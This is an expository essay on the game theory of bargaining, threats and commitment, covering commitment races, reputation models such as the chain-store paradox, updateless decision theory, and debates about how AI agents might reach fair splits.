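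Attitudes to risk, however, do affect Nash's solution. If Ben's utility is the square root of the money he gets and Ann's is the money itself, Nash's solution gives Ann $6.67 and Ben $3.33. Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives Ann $6.18 and Ben $3.82. Ben gets less because he is more cautious, which may be because he is poor.

### When the two sides use different theories

Since no solution is neutral, two sincere agents may use different ones. In the example where Ben can keep at most $6, Ann might follow Kalai and Smorodinsky and claim $6.25, while Ben follows Nash and claims $5. The fallback offers described earlier can handle this disagreement. Under Armstrong's variant, each gets the share the other thinks is fair for them, so Ann gets $5 and Ben gets $3.75. Together they lose $1.25.

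A dispute over whether threats count is much harder to handle. Suppose the threatener with the $100 weapon sincerely believes in the CoCo value and the target believes in an equal split. Armstrong's variant would give the target −$44.50 and the threatener $5, so the threatener would still gain and the target would be much worse off than if the two had never met. Yudkowsky's condition is that an agent should end up below the disagreement point only if its opponent does too. This would rule out the outcome, but the two sides have different disagreement points in mind. The target thinks it is zero for both, and the threatener thinks it is −$100 for the target and −$1 for itself.

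The target's choice of fair point also determines how often it can safely give in to a demand for $54.50. If the fair point gives the threatener $5 and a refusal costs the threatener $1, the target can safely concede with a probability of at most (5 + 1)/(54.5 + 1), or about 11 percent. If the target accepts the CoCo value as fair, that limit is 100 percent, and the target pays every time.

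## What if the other side has committed first or ignores the policy?

Even if a target announces a fair point and a safe concession probability, the threatener may have already bound itself to an unfair demand. The announcement then comes too late to deter that threatener, and refusing the demand hurts both sides. Whether the target should still follow its policy depends on why the threatener committed and whether other threateners will look at such policies before they commit.

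### Tying one's own hands

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up some freedom of choice. He imagined a house worth $20,000 to one buyer and no more than $15,000 to anyone else. Any price in between would suit both the buyer and the seller. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. At a price of $17,000, he would gain $3,000 on the house and lose $5,000 on the bet, so he would walk away. A seller who knows about the bet does best to take the $16,000.

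The buyer's bet works only if the seller learns of it before she makes one of her own. Suppose she has bet $5,000 that she won't accept less than $19,000, and neither knows about the other's bet. At every price, at least one of them would lose more on the bet than they could gain from the sale, so the house goes unsold and together they miss out on $5,000 of possible gains. Schelling warned that a bargainer may commit to demanding more than the other side can concede.

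Each side therefore has a reason to commit before the other does, even if that means committing with less thought. Researchers call this a commitment race, and it can happen even when neither side is reckless. If two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of some resource, and each needs time to verify the other's actions, both may lock in the demand before either learns what the other has done.

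### How long to hold out

Bargainers are rarely sure whether the other side is bound or only pretending. Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul modelled this in *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000). Each side has a small chance of being a stubborn type, which makes a fixed demand and never accepts less. Otherwise it is flexible, but it can imitate the stubborn type for as long as it likes. Once both have made their demands, they wait until one of them concedes. Both lose by waiting, because money is worth less the later it arrives.

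Suppose Ann and Ben each demand $6 of the $10, and a day's delay lowers the value of money by 1 percent. If Ann concedes, she gets $4. By waiting another day, she loses 1 percent of that, or 4 cents. If Ben concedes during that day, she gets $6 and so gains $2. She is indifferent between waiting and yielding if the chance of this is 2 percent, because 2 percent of $2 is 4 cents. In general, if r is the rate at which Ann's money loses value,

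Ben's rate of conceding = r × (Ann's payoff if she concedes) / (Ann's extra payoff if Ben concedes first)

If a flexible Ben conceded faster than this, Ann would wait for him. If he conceded more slowly, she would give in at once, so he would do better not to concede at all. The outcome is stable only if each side concedes at the rate that keeps the other indifferent between waiting and conceding. Each side's rate therefore depends on the other's payoffs and patience.

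The longer Ben holds out, the more likely it is that he is stubborn. If that chance was 5 percent at the start, it reaches 100 percent after about 150 days. At a rate of 2 percent a day, the probability that Ben hasn't yet conceded has by then fallen to 5 percent, so only a stubborn Ben would still be holding out. A flexible Ann expects only $4, because holding out is worth the same to her on average as conceding immediately, and the same is true of a flexible Ben. Both would have done better with an equal split. In one case out of 400, both are stubborn and never agree.

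A stronger reputation for stubbornness is valuable. If the chance that Ben is stubborn is 10 percent instead of 5, he will have conceded by day 115 if he is flexible. Ann, if flexible, has to concede by the same day, because nobody keeps waiting for an opponent who is certain never to concede. Conceding at a rate of 2 percent a day is too slow for her to meet that deadline, so she also has to concede at the start with a probability of one half. That raises Ben's expected payoff to $5 and leaves hers at $4.

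A greedier demand doesn't have this effect. In the table, each side again has a 5 percent chance of being stubborn, and the payoffs are those of flexible types.

| Ann demands | Ben demands | Who concedes at the start | Ann expects | Ben expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | $6 | Neither | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| $6 | $7 | Ben, 53% of the time | $4.58 | $4.00 |
| $5 | $6 | Ben, 45% of the time | $4.45 | $5.00 |

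When Ben demands $7, Ann would get only $3 by conceding, so she loses less by waiting. In equilibrium, Ben then concedes at a lower rate, so his holding out is weaker evidence that he is stubborn, and he has to make up for this by often conceding at the start. In the last row, Ann asks for no more than half, and Ben gets no more by claiming $6 than by agreeing with her. Ann's advantage grows as stubborn types become rarer. If each side had a one-in-a-million chance of being stubborn, Ben would concede at the start 94 percent of the time. Abreu and Gul show that if stubborn types make a wide range of demands but are all very rare, two equally patient sides agree almost at once on a nearly equal split.

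Accepting unfair demands at random also sets the chance of a concession so that the other side has nothing to gain, but the comparison is different. In Abreu and Gul's model, Ann concedes at a rate that makes Ben indifferent between waiting and yielding once he has made his demand. Under the randomised rule, she accepts his demand with a probability that leaves him slightly worse off than if he had asked for a fair split. The difference is clearest when Ann is certain that Ben is stubborn. In the model, a flexible Ann then gives in immediately and Ben gets $6, so anyone who could become visibly stubborn would want to, though the model assumes that nobody can. Under the randomised rule, he averages just under $5.

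Ann could also delay accepting instead of randomising. If she waits a little over 18 days, Ben's $6 is worth slightly less to him than $5 on the first day, and her own $4 is worth about $3.33, the same as her average under the randomised rule. But on each of those days she would rather accept than keep waiting, so she needs to be able to stick to her policy.

### A stone with a threat written on it

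According to Samin, a target that can stick to its policy doesn't need to care who committed first. If a proposer has bound himself to offering $4 whatever happens, the responder should still accept only as often as the rule allows, because accepting more often would encourage others to bind themselves too. Samin's limiting case is a stone with "Threat" written on it. Although the stone can't react to anything, Samin would respond to it exactly as he would to a person making the same demand, because this gives people less reason to throw stones at him.

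One of his readers gave the example of a rock with "$9" painted on it as the proposer in the ultimatum game. A responder who always makes the best reply accepts the remaining $1, so the rock earns more than a clever proposer would. Against a responder who uses Samin's rule, the rock averages just under $5.

Another reader asked about real boulders. Samin advises a target that knows nothing about a threatener's payoffs not to give in, but a driver should swerve to avoid a boulder rolling towards the car. People should also get out of the way of a charging animal that isn't intelligent enough to predict anyone's policy. But if sensible agents avoid boulders, others have an incentive to become as much like boulders as possible, or never to think about other people's policies at all.

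Samin replied that by a stone he meant a player with fixed behaviour and known payoffs. A driver should swerve for a natural boulder because swerving doesn't cause more boulders to fall. But if someone sent the boulder, or turned into one, expecting some drivers to swerve, it is a threat like any other. The same test applied to Alice when she altered herself to enjoy pressing her button. A commenter noted that companies do something similar when they have customers deal with staff who have no authority to change the terms.

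The test depends on the boulder's history, which the driver may not know. A driver who can't tell natural boulders from sent ones has to swerve at the same rate for both. If that rate is below 100 percent, the driver will sometimes hit a natural boulder, and will benefit from the policy only if other people notice it and send fewer boulders.

### Updateless agents

Sticking to a policy after the other side has committed means acting as one would have chosen to act before learning of the commitment. Updateless decision theory applies this principle generally. An ordinary agent updates its probabilities on what it observes and then takes the act that looks best. An updateless agent instead finds the policy that looked best under its prior, the probabilities it held before the observation, and does what that policy prescribes for its current situation.

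In counterfactual mugging, a standard example, someone reliable tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, he gives the agent $1,000, but only if he predicts that it would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses money, so an ordinary agent refuses. An updateless agent pays, because before the toss a policy of paying was worth ½ × $1,000 − ½ × $100 = $450. It can likewise refuse a threat that has already arrived, if refusing such threats looked like the best policy beforehand.

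This seems to remove the need for a race, because an agent that will act on the best policy anyway doesn't have to hurry to bind itself, but it can still go badly when both sides reason this way. Suppose two updateless drivers play Chicken, and neither lets its choice depend on what the other does. If s is the probability that the other driver swerves, going straight has an expected utility of 5s − 100(1 − s), and swerving has −(1 − s). Going straight is better when s is above 99/104, or about 95 percent. If both drivers' priors put s at 96 percent, both will go straight and crash, even though neither has miscalculated. If one driver's prior is 96 percent and the other's is 94, the first goes straight and wins because the second swerves.

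Martín Soto, a researcher who has worked on formal versions of the theory, argues that the problem is a fundamental trade-off. A driver who acts on information can avoid a crash by swerving when the other driver has gone straight, but this lets the other driver force the swerve by going straight first. An agent can't escape the problem by learning everything and then deciding what to use, because that decision would also depend on what it had learned. Thinking creates the same problem, because working out what an opponent will probably do is a rough way of observing it. An agent might therefore commit after a few seconds' thought, for fear that more thought would persuade it to back down.

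Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information. It can learn whatever it likes and react as its earlier self would have wanted, so learning can hurt it only if someone accepts a loss to punish it specifically for having learned. Soto agreed, and said he had been simplifying when he described agents as scared of information. He meant that an agent has to decide in advance which of its actions will depend on which facts. The right choice depends on its prior, and agents with different priors may make incompatible choices.

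Greater intelligence may not help agents much in reaching an efficient agreement. Soto thinks this task is less like beating a human at Go, which gets easier as a machine improves, than like beating a copy of oneself, which doesn't. Smarter agents are better at finding ways to coordinate, but also ways to get a little more than their share. Someone who believes that the ability to coordinate will grow faster needs a further argument.

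A variant called open-minded updatelessness solves part of the problem. When an agent using it becomes aware of a possibility it had never considered, it revises its prior and asks what it would have committed to if it had known of that possibility all along. For example, an agent that planned to go straight because it had never thought of opponents who go straight regardless can reconsider when it meets one. But the researcher who named commitment races pointed out that this gives opponents a new way to influence the agent. They can behave in some crazy way that it hadn't imagined, so that it revises its prior and concludes that it should have planned to give in.

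### DiGiovanni's objection

In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), Anthony DiGiovanni applies this reasoning to policies like Samin's. DiGiovanni calls it a "Fair Policy" to commit to a fair demand and reject unfair ones in proportion to their unfairness. DiGiovanni argues that even if all agents who want a symmetric split agreed on which one, this policy wouldn't reliably prevent conflict unless opponents chose their own policies in response to it or nearly all of them adopted it too.

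A target can't rely on the threatener to respond to its policy, because the threatener can ignore the target's commitments just as the target ignores the threatener's. The target does so to keep others from exploiting it, and the threatener may do so because it expects many agents to comply with a demand as long as it is unconditional. One of Samin's readers described the symmetry in similar terms, saying that each side wants a policy that doesn't depend on the other's, targets so that threateners will leave them alone and threateners so that targets will comply.

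The other possibility is that nearly everyone capable of high-stakes bargaining adopts the Fair Policy independently. When agents have to commit before they can communicate, this would require them to reason in nearly the same way, and to treat their own choice as settling what the others choose. DiGiovanni gives several reasons to doubt that they will:

- Agents may have to make important commitments before they have become very good at reasoning, particularly in a race.
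- Two agents with the same decision theory can still model the situation differently, notice different evidence, or take different shortcuts in their calculations.
- No way of bargaining is best against everyone, so agents that have dealt with different opponents may have learned different ways.

He makes a similar objection to Yudkowsky's lists of fallback offers. In his example, an AI called Friendly shares human values and another called Clippy doesn't. The lists help only if Clippy agrees to use them. Clippy opts out because it is very confident that Friendly would otherwise back down, doesn't think conflict would be especially bad, and expects Friendly to demand more once both know that the lists will prevent a disaster.

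Whether Clippy expects to gain by opting out depends heavily on how likely it thinks Friendly is to back down. Suppose they are dividing $10 and Friendly's list starts from an equal split, so Clippy can get at most $5 by taking part. Outside the procedure, it would demand $8, and a conflict would cost it $1. Clippy then expects to do better by opting out if it thinks Friendly is more than two-thirds likely to back down. If a conflict would cost it $20, that threshold rises to about 89 percent. DiGiovanni suspects that Clippy shouldn't be so confident, but says this needs a separate argument.

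Friendly could promise to demand no more if Clippy takes part than it would have if Clippy had opted out. However, Clippy would need to verify how Friendly would have behaved in that case, which may be much harder than checking an ordinary commitment.

### Why a bargainer may prefer not to look

DiGiovanni, in *Taboo "equilibrium"* (2026), explains why agents able to read each other's program code may choose not to do so before they commit. Suppose Ann has registered her program on a server that both sides trust, and Ben can read it before he chooses his own. If he reads it, he can choose a compatible demand and be sure of avoiding conflict. But Ann can foresee this, and she may have written her program to demand more if Ben has looked. This is profitable for her because his looking is evidence that he means to adjust to her demand. Ben then has to choose between reading the program, which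 gets him a safe but worse deal, and not reading it, which could get him a better deal but carries some risk of conflict.

He could instead not read Ann's program and write one that lowers his demand if it turns out to be incompatible with hers. That has the same problem, because her program can demand more from any program that does this. They can then only hope that they think similarly enough for their demands to match anyway. DiGiovanni doubts this for the reasons given earlier, and also because they may have different evidence when they choose.

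DiGiovanni concludes only that agents can't guarantee compatible demands, not that conflict is inevitable or rational. He rejects the standard assumption that rational players will reach a Nash equilibrium, in which each side's strategy is the best reply to what the other actually does. Game theorists have proved that players can learn to reach one under some conditions, but he doubts that past behaviour is a good enough guide here. An opponent's record may come from dealings with much lower stakes, and its view of others may have changed since.

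The target can also use ignorance to protect itself. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes an agent that wants to adopt a sophisticated policy but can't yet prove to others that it has done so. In the meantime, an opponent might commit to a high demand to influence it. The agent can visibly cut itself off from news of the opponent's commitments, which shows that such a commitment would be useless. This is risky because the opponent may do the same.

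The model leaves out some things that could help a target. It assumes that every commitment is fully credible, and it considers two agents at a time, so no target can build a reputation for refusing. A threatener that expects to deal with many targets learns something about their policies whether it wants to or not.

### The exchange of 2026

Samin and DiGiovanni argued about this in 2026, in the discussion of DiGiovanni's research agenda on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave everyone at least as well off. DiGiovanni wrote in the agenda that even advanced AI systems might fail to agree on what is fair. Samin commented that smart agents would solve this straightforwardly if they used logical decision theory (a family that includes functional and updateless decision theory), and pointed to his rule for giving in at random.

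In reply, DiGiovanni accepted that an opponent who knows the target's policy has no reason to threaten the target, and that the policy limits the damage if the opponent does so anyway. But he said this overlooked the problem, which is that the opponent may have committed earlier, when it expected the target to use some other policy. The commitment then turns out to be a mistake, but it could still have been the best choice given what the opponent expected at the time.

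Samin argues in the original post that the target can make the right decision regardless of when it hears about an opponent's commitment, and that other agents will see that threats against it don't pay and will rarely make any. The first claim, about how the target should act, seems defensible. But DiGiovanni is right that it doesn't establish the second, which is a prediction about other agents.

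The opponent's beliefs matter even more because the rule sets the concession probability just below the point where threats become profitable. Suppose an opponent in Chicken can't see the target's policy. It thinks there is some chance that the target is a pushover who always swerves, and that otherwise the target swerves with a fixed probability. If the opponent doesn't commit, the two players toss a coin and the opponent gets 2 on average.

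| Chance that a target who isn't a pushover swerves | Opponent's payoff from committing against such a target | Committing pays if the chance of a pushover is above | Such a target's payoff against a committed opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| just under 97% | just under 2 | almost 0% | −3.8 |
| 95% | −0.25 | 43% | −6.0 |
| 90% | −5.5 | 71% | −10.9 |
| 0% | −100 | 97% | −100 |

At the ceiling, an opponent that sees even a small chance that the target is a pushover will commit. Swerving 90 percent of the time deters the opponent unless it thinks a clear majority of targets are pushovers, but the target then loses almost three times as much in each encounter with a committed opponent. The target can't deter the opponent by switching policies, because the opponent can't see which policy this particular target uses and decides based on its general impression of targets.

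Samin's rule can still be worth using if some opponents ignore it. Suppose a share n of opponents always go straight, and the rest adapt to the target's policy. A target that always swerves gets −1 against every opponent. A target that uses the rule gets −3.8 against those who never adapt and 2 against the rest, which is better on average as long as n is below about 51 percent. With outright refusal, where the target tosses coins with willing opponents but otherwise never swerves, n would have to be below 3 percent to do better than always swerving.

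That tolerance nearly disappears when the other side loses little from conflict. If the opponent drives the lorry and loses only 5 in a crash, the rule beats always swerving only if fewer than about 9 percent of opponents are unresponsive. If the opponent loses nothing, the limit is about 5 percent. Clippy is this kind of opponent because it loses little from conflict.

### What could favour the target

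The target and the threatener are in logically similar positions, but their positions may differ in practice. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* doesn't predict that aggressive demands will be the norm. More kinds of agents will accept a symmetric demand than an unfair one, so a symmetric demand is safer for someone who has to commit without knowing the other side's demand.

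Suppose pairs of people divide $10 by choosing demands without seeing each other's, and they get what they asked for only if the demands total $10 or less. If nobody asks for less than $4, asking for $5 succeeds against people who ask for $4 or $5, while asking for $6 succeeds only against those who ask for $4. Asking for $6 therefore earns more on average only when people who ask for $4 outnumber those who ask for $5 by more than five to one. If people also lose something when they fail to agree, the ratio has to be even higher. Ben's difficulties with greedy demands in Abreu and Gul's model also suggest that modest demands have an advantage.

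A formal model closer to Schelling's original idea also gives some support. Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, assumes that bargainers can commit because backing down carries a penalty, and that their demands determine how far they are committed. When the penalty is very large, the model predicts the Kalai solution, which gives the two sides gains in a fixed proportion. But Dutta finds that agreement is immediate when the bargainers are familiar with each other, and bargainers in a commitment race may not be.

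Targets can also help each other. If a thousand targets are equally likely to face a threatener who can't tell them apart, a single target that stops giving in lowers the threatener's estimate of the chance that a target will give in by only a tenth of a percentage point, and it alone bears the harm that follows from its refusals. If they all stop giving in, they can make the threat unprofitable. One participant in a discussion of commitment races observed that most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is rare in most countries because governments suppress it. Victims' families don't have to be good at refusing ransom demands as long as someone acts on behalf of all of them.

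The same participant, the researcher who named commitment races, expects many agents to have a built-in resistance to bullying, from evolution, culture or training. An aggressive commitment looks attractive to someone who expects opponents to calculate the best reply and give in, but much less so if enough of them would fight or join forces against the aggressor. A critic replied that a bully may still attack, even though this resistance guarantees that it won't profit, because it may have committed before learning about the resistance. The critic agreed that such commitments are probably rare, because they would appeal mainly to agents with little to lose.

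Threateners may have advantages of their own. Some can move first, and some can easily make it look as if they would act the same way whatever the target's policy. An exploiter that loses almost nothing when a threat fails also needs only a few targets to give in.

Symmetric splits are least appealing when the two sides differ in what they can do. DiGiovanni accepts that agents can coordinate more easily in symmetric games, but points out that asymmetric games have several outcomes that look fair. For example, the CoCo and ROSE values differ widely when only one side has a weapon, although both formulas apply the same rules to both sides. Two agents could therefore each commit to a demand they consider impartial and still end up in a conflict.

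## Does a concession to one opponent bring demands from others?

A target that will face further opponents has to consider what they will learn from how it treats this one. When they see a concession, they revise their opinion of the target, and how far they revise it depends on who else would have conceded. Suppose they think the target is either firm or weak. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, then gives

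odds that it is firm after a concession = odds before × (chance that a firm target concedes) / (chance that a weak target concedes)

The fraction is zero if firm targets never concede, so a single concession proves that the target is weak. If firm targets concede as often as weak ones, the fraction is 1 and observers learn nothing from a concession. Game theorists have modeled both extremes.

### The chain-store paradox

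In 1978 the economist Reinhard Selten described a chain store with branches in, say, 20 towns. In one town after another, a local competitor decides whether to open a shop. If one opens, the chain can share the market, which is the concession here, or start a price war that hurts both. Each competitor sees what happened in the earlier towns. The payoffs below fit the version in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982).

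| | Chain gets | Competitor gets |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor stays out | 2 | 0 |
| Competitor opens, chain shares | 0 | 1/2 |
| Competitor opens, chain fights | −1 | −1/2 |

Backward induction implies that the chain should share in every town, even though fighting the first few competitors seems like an obvious way to scare off the rest. In the 20th town, the chain has no later competitors to scare off, so it shares, and the competitor opens. In the 19th town, a fight would cost 1 and couldn't change what happens in the 20th, so the chain shares there too. The same argument applies to the 18th town, and so on back to the first. All 20 competitors open and the chain gets nothing, although it would have made 40 if they had all stayed out.

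Selten himself thought it more natural for the chain to fight early on. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) point out in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* that the argument oddly implies that even a competitor who has watched the chain fight everyone so far should expect it to share next time. Competitors learn nothing from a fight because they are already certain of the chain's preferences.

### A small doubt restores deterrence

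Kreps and Wilson removed that certainty. Suppose competitors think there is a 10 percent chance that the chain is tough, meaning it enjoys price wars and always fights. Otherwise it is weak and has the payoffs in the table.

A competitor gains by opening only if a fight is less likely than not. Since a tough chain always fights, each fight that was less likely than not more than doubles the probability that the chain is tough. Three such fights would raise that probability from 10 percent to above 80 percent, and then nobody else would open. A weak chain with many towns left would accept the losses from three fights to keep competitors out of the rest. Competitors can work this out, so they stay out from the start.

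This changes near the end, when a weak chain has less left to protect.

| Towns left | Chance that the chain is tough | How often a weak chain would fight | Overall chance of a fight | Competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 10% | Always | 100% | Stays out |
| 4 | 10% | 7 times in 9 | 80% | Stays out |
| 3 | 10% | 1 time in 3 | 40% | Opens |
| 2, after one fight | 25% | 1 time in 3 | 50% | Indifferent |
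| 1, after two fights | 50% | Never | 50% | Indifferent |

With four towns left, a weak chain would start choosing at random between fighting and sharing, but it would still fight often enough to keep that competitor out. With three left, the chance of a fight falls to 40 percent, so the competitor opens. If the chain fights, the probability that it is tough rises to 0.1/0.4, or 25 percent, and the next competitor stays out half the time. A weak chain therefore expects to break even by fighting, because it loses 1 and then has an even chance of gaining 2. If the chain shares instead, everyone knows it is weak, and every remaining competitor opens.

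A weak chain therefore keeps 17 of the 20 towns to itself and makes 34, whereas it made nothing when everyone was certain of its preferences. In general, a competitor stays out if the chance of toughness is above (1/2)ⁿ, where n is the number of towns left. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of toughness deters all but the last nine competitors.

Milgrom and Roberts get a similar result when competitors have a different doubt, suspecting that the chain may fight out of fixed habit rather than calculation. Suppose each competitor could earn at least three quarters as much elsewhere as it would from a shared market. If competitors initially put the chance of such a habit at one in a thousand, at most four will open against a chain that always fights, however many towns there are. If they put it at one in a million, at most nine will. In the model, a reputation is also worth more to a target that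 can use it more often or sooner. However, competitors with very poor alternatives open even when they are certain of a fight.

An opponent may be deterred even if it knows that the target is weak. Milgrom and Roberts give an example in which a chain store faces two competitors, one after the other. The chain and the first competitor both know that sharing a market pays the chain more than fighting over it, but the chain isn't sure whether the second competitor knows this. Fighting the first competitor would cost the chain 0.2 and have an even chance of keeping the second out of a market worth 1, for an average net gain of 0.3. The chain would therefore fight, so the first competitor stays out.

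The chain's advantage shrinks if a single opponent keeps coming back and has a reputation of its own. Kreps and Wilson analyse a version with very frequent encounters in which the opponent may also be tough, meaning it gains by entering even if the chain fights. With the payoffs above, a chain that has a 10 percent chance of being tough keeps its advantage only while the opponent's chance of being tough is below about 32 percent. Above that, a weak chain is under pressure to give way at once.

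These results depend on which doubt the modeller assumes players have, and Kreps and Wilson suspect that a clever choice could produce almost any outcome. Rosenthal, another economist who worked on the paradox, wanted players to treat such games as one-person decisions and assign a probability to every later move. Kreps and Wilson object that this replaces their assumption about what competitors know with one about how competitors behave. They also admit that reputations are unusually fragile in their model, where a reputation for always fighting is powerful because one concession destroys it.

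### Conceding to save resources

In the chain-store models, a fight costs money but doesn't reduce the target's ability to fight again. *Rational Appeasement* (Treisman 2004) adds limited resources, which can reverse the models' conclusion.

Suppose an empire collects a tax of 12 from each of two provinces. The north decides whether to stop paying, and the empire decides whether to fight. Then the south and the empire face the same choices. A war costs each side 10, and the empire recovers the tax by fighting only if it is strong. The provinces think there is a 90 percent chance that it is. But a war uses up troops and money, so even a strong empire would recover only 12/1.6 = 7.5 in a second war.

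If the north refuses and a strong empire fights, the empire gains 12 − 10 = 2. It would then have to spend 10 to recover 7.5 in the south, so the south can safely refuse too, and the empire's total stays at 2. If the empire instead concedes to the north, the south faces an empire at full strength. The south would lose 22 by refusing a strong empire and nothing by refusing a weak one, or 19.8 on average, so it pays the 12. A strong empire is therefore 10 better off conceding to the north than fighting it. A weak empire also concedes, so the south can't infer from the concession which kind it faces.

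If wars didn't weaken the empire, a strong one would be willing to fight in the south as well, and a weak one could deter the south by fighting in the north to look strong. Treisman works out when each policy can be an equilibrium. Let t be the tax, k the cost of a war, π the chance that the empire is strong, and α the factor by which a war reduces what the next one recovers. Fighting can deter reliably only if

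αk ≤ t ≤ αkπ/(α − π)

and conceding can deter only if t is at least k and no more than either 2αk or kπ/(1 − π). With k = 10, π = 0.9 and α = 1.6, the ranges are as follows.

| Tax | Can fighting in the north deter the south? | Can conceding in the north deter the south? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | No | No |
| 10 to 16 | No | Yes |
| 16 to 20.6 | Yes | Only if a war would look like a sign of weakness |
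| 20.6 to 26.7 | Partly | Only if a war would look like a sign of weakness |
| 26.7 to 32 | No | Yes |
| Above 32 | No | No |

Both policies can therefore be equilibria when the tax is between 16 and 20.6, but the case for conceding there is weak because it requires the south to take an unexpected war as a sign that the empire is weak. Treisman grants that this belief might seem unreasonable. If the south instead took a war as proof of strength, conceding would be an equilibrium only in the two ranges marked "Yes".

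At a tax of 30, for example, fighting in the north fails even if it convinces the south that the empire is strong. The south would lose 30/1.6 + 10 = 28.75 by refusing, which is less than the tax, so it refuses. Against an empire at full strength, it would lose 36 on average by refusing, so it would pay the tax.

A target that expects more aggressive opponents later can have more reason to concede now, because it will need its strength for them. Treisman also shows that a target that sets its own demands should ask less of those who lose least by fighting.

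Two historical cases illustrate the argument, though Treisman doesn't present them as a test. Britain gave way to the United States in 1895–96 over the border between Venezuela and British Guiana. The concession didn't embolden France, which backed down when its expedition met British forces at Fashoda in Sudan in 1898. Spain under Philip IV, by contrast, fought repeatedly to protect its prestige. While it campaigned in Italy, its funding for the war in the Netherlands fell from 39 million florins in 1621–25 to 29 million in 1626–30, and the Dutch stepped up their attacks.

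In this model, a concession deters the south only by rewarding the north, so each province would like to rebel first. The model also assumes that the north doesn't use its gains to mount a stronger challenge later.

### Demands the target can't see clearly

So far, the target has known exactly what it was conceding. Wolitzky (2022), in *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, studies a responder who gets only a noisy signal of how much the other side has claimed. Suppose Ann and Ben share an orchard that yields $10 of fruit a week. Ben picks first, and Ann has only a rough count of what he took. She can accept what is left or start a quarrel that costs them both the week's fruit. Ben can take so much, for instance by damaging the trees, that Ann would be better off quarrelling.

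If this happens only once, Ben takes the whole $10 whenever there is any chance Ann will accept. She is then indifferent between accepting and quarreling, and she quarrels if the count looks high enough, which stops him from taking more. If the noise has a standard deviation of $10, they avoid a quarrel only 38 percent of the time.

When they meet every week, the outcome depends on whether Ben also sees the count. Suppose he does, and they have settled on $5 each, with a quarrel whenever the count exceeds some limit. Ben keeps to $5 because taking more makes a high count more likely, and any quarrel may become permanent. So if the count exceeds the limit one week, Ann believes that Ben probably took only $5, and quarrelling will cost her the other $5. She quarrels anyway, because they both know the count was high, and if she didn't, their arrangement would end in permanent conflict. Wolitzky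 proves that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any split in this way, provided that very high signals are strong enough evidence of a large claim.

If only Ann sees the count, this no longer works. After a high count she would rather keep her $5 than quarrel, and nobody could tell that she had let anything pass. So she always accepts, and Ben takes more until he is taking everything. They can still keep quarrels rare, but Ann gets nothing from the orchard. Wolitzky's proof covers strategies that depend only on what both sides have seen, except that the responder, here Ann, can also use the current signal, here the count. It leaves open whether more complicated strategies could deter Ben, but Wolitzky suspects they might be unrealistic.

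A target can therefore benefit from committing to publish what it observes. Wolitzky's example is computer hacking, where firms and governments often prefer to hide an attack so that they won't have to decide how to respond.

If a quarrel never ends once it starts, publishing can't prevent one forever, and the chance that one has broken out approaches 100 percent over time. If that chance levelled off below 100 percent, Ben would eventually face almost no risk of a quarrel and could then take as much as possible every week.

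### What makes a concession a weak precedent

The formula at the start implies that a concession is a weak precedent if a firm target would often have made it too. A target can arrange this by stating a rule in advance. Suppose a responder announces that she will accept offers of $4 out of $10 with 75 percent probability, which is below the ceiling of 83 percent. Proposers are 90 percent confident that she follows the rule, and otherwise think she is a pushover who accepts everything. Under the chain-store logic, one concession would ruin her reputation. Here, one acceptance lowers their confidence from 90 to 87 percent, and offering $4 doesn't become profitable until she has accepted six times in a row. A single refusal fully restores her reputation, because a pushover would never refuse. If her rule were to accept 81 percent of the time, two acceptances in a row would make offering $4 profitable.

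A stated rule works much less well against extortion, where the safe concession probability is low. In the earlier example, the threatener gained 5 from a payment and lost 1 by carrying out the threat, so the safe probability of paying was at most 1/6. If threateners have the same 10 percent doubt about the rule, the target can deter them only by paying less than about 7 percent of the time. Once they see one payment, their confidence in the rule falls from 90 percent to 40 percent or less, and threats become profitable.

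A visible cost to the threatener works differently, because it removes the profit from making a demand even if observers are sure the target will concede again. When Bob pays Alice $299 after she has spent $300 on her button, others learn that he will pay $299, but they can't profit from this if their buttons also cost $300. Someone who can build one for $200 will still make $99, and people who hear about the payment but not the button's cost may wrongly conclude that Alice made a profit.

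Differences between cases can also limit what observers infer. Treisman argues that appeasing a nuclear-armed North Korea wouldn't suggest that the United States lacked the resolve to fight countries without nuclear weapons. By the same reasoning, observers learn little about a target's resolve when it withdraws from a war that has become very expensive, since a resolute target would withdraw too. Treisman also notes that scholars have found only sketchy evidence that states lose their reputation for resolve by backing down. Observers have to be able to see the difference for themselves, because a weak target would also claim that its case was special. And a known exception gives challengers a reason to qualify for it, for instance by acquiring nuclear weapons.

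Secrecy keeps other challengers from learning of a concession, but the threatener still knows and can return or tell others. Secrecy also makes a good reputation harder to build. If weak targets can hide nine out of ten concessions, they will appear not to have conceded at least 90 percent of the time, so a clean record is poor evidence of firmness. If the target also hides the demand, it has the same problem as Ann when only she sees the count, because it can let a demand pass without anyone knowing it noticed.

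## What if each concession makes the same opponent stronger?

A target can lose from a concession even if no other challenger hears of it, because the threatener may use its gain to demand more. Someone who hands over a hilltop fort, for example, also makes their neighbour harder to fight. The threatener can promise that this demand will be its last, but once it is stronger it will have a reason to make another. This is a commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer some deal to a fight but can't make it because one of them would later gain by breaking it.

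### The bargaining range

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the fact that war wastes resources. Suppose two sides can share $100 if they agree, or each pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30. More generally, let the whole prize be 1, let p be the threatener's chance of winning, and let c₁ and c₂ be the costs of war to the threatener and the target. If both are indifferent to risk, they prefer a deal to fighting whenever it gives the threatener a share x such that

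p − c₁ < x < p + c₂

This interval is the bargaining range. It can vanish if the two sides disagree about the odds. If each were sure of winning, each would hold out for $80.

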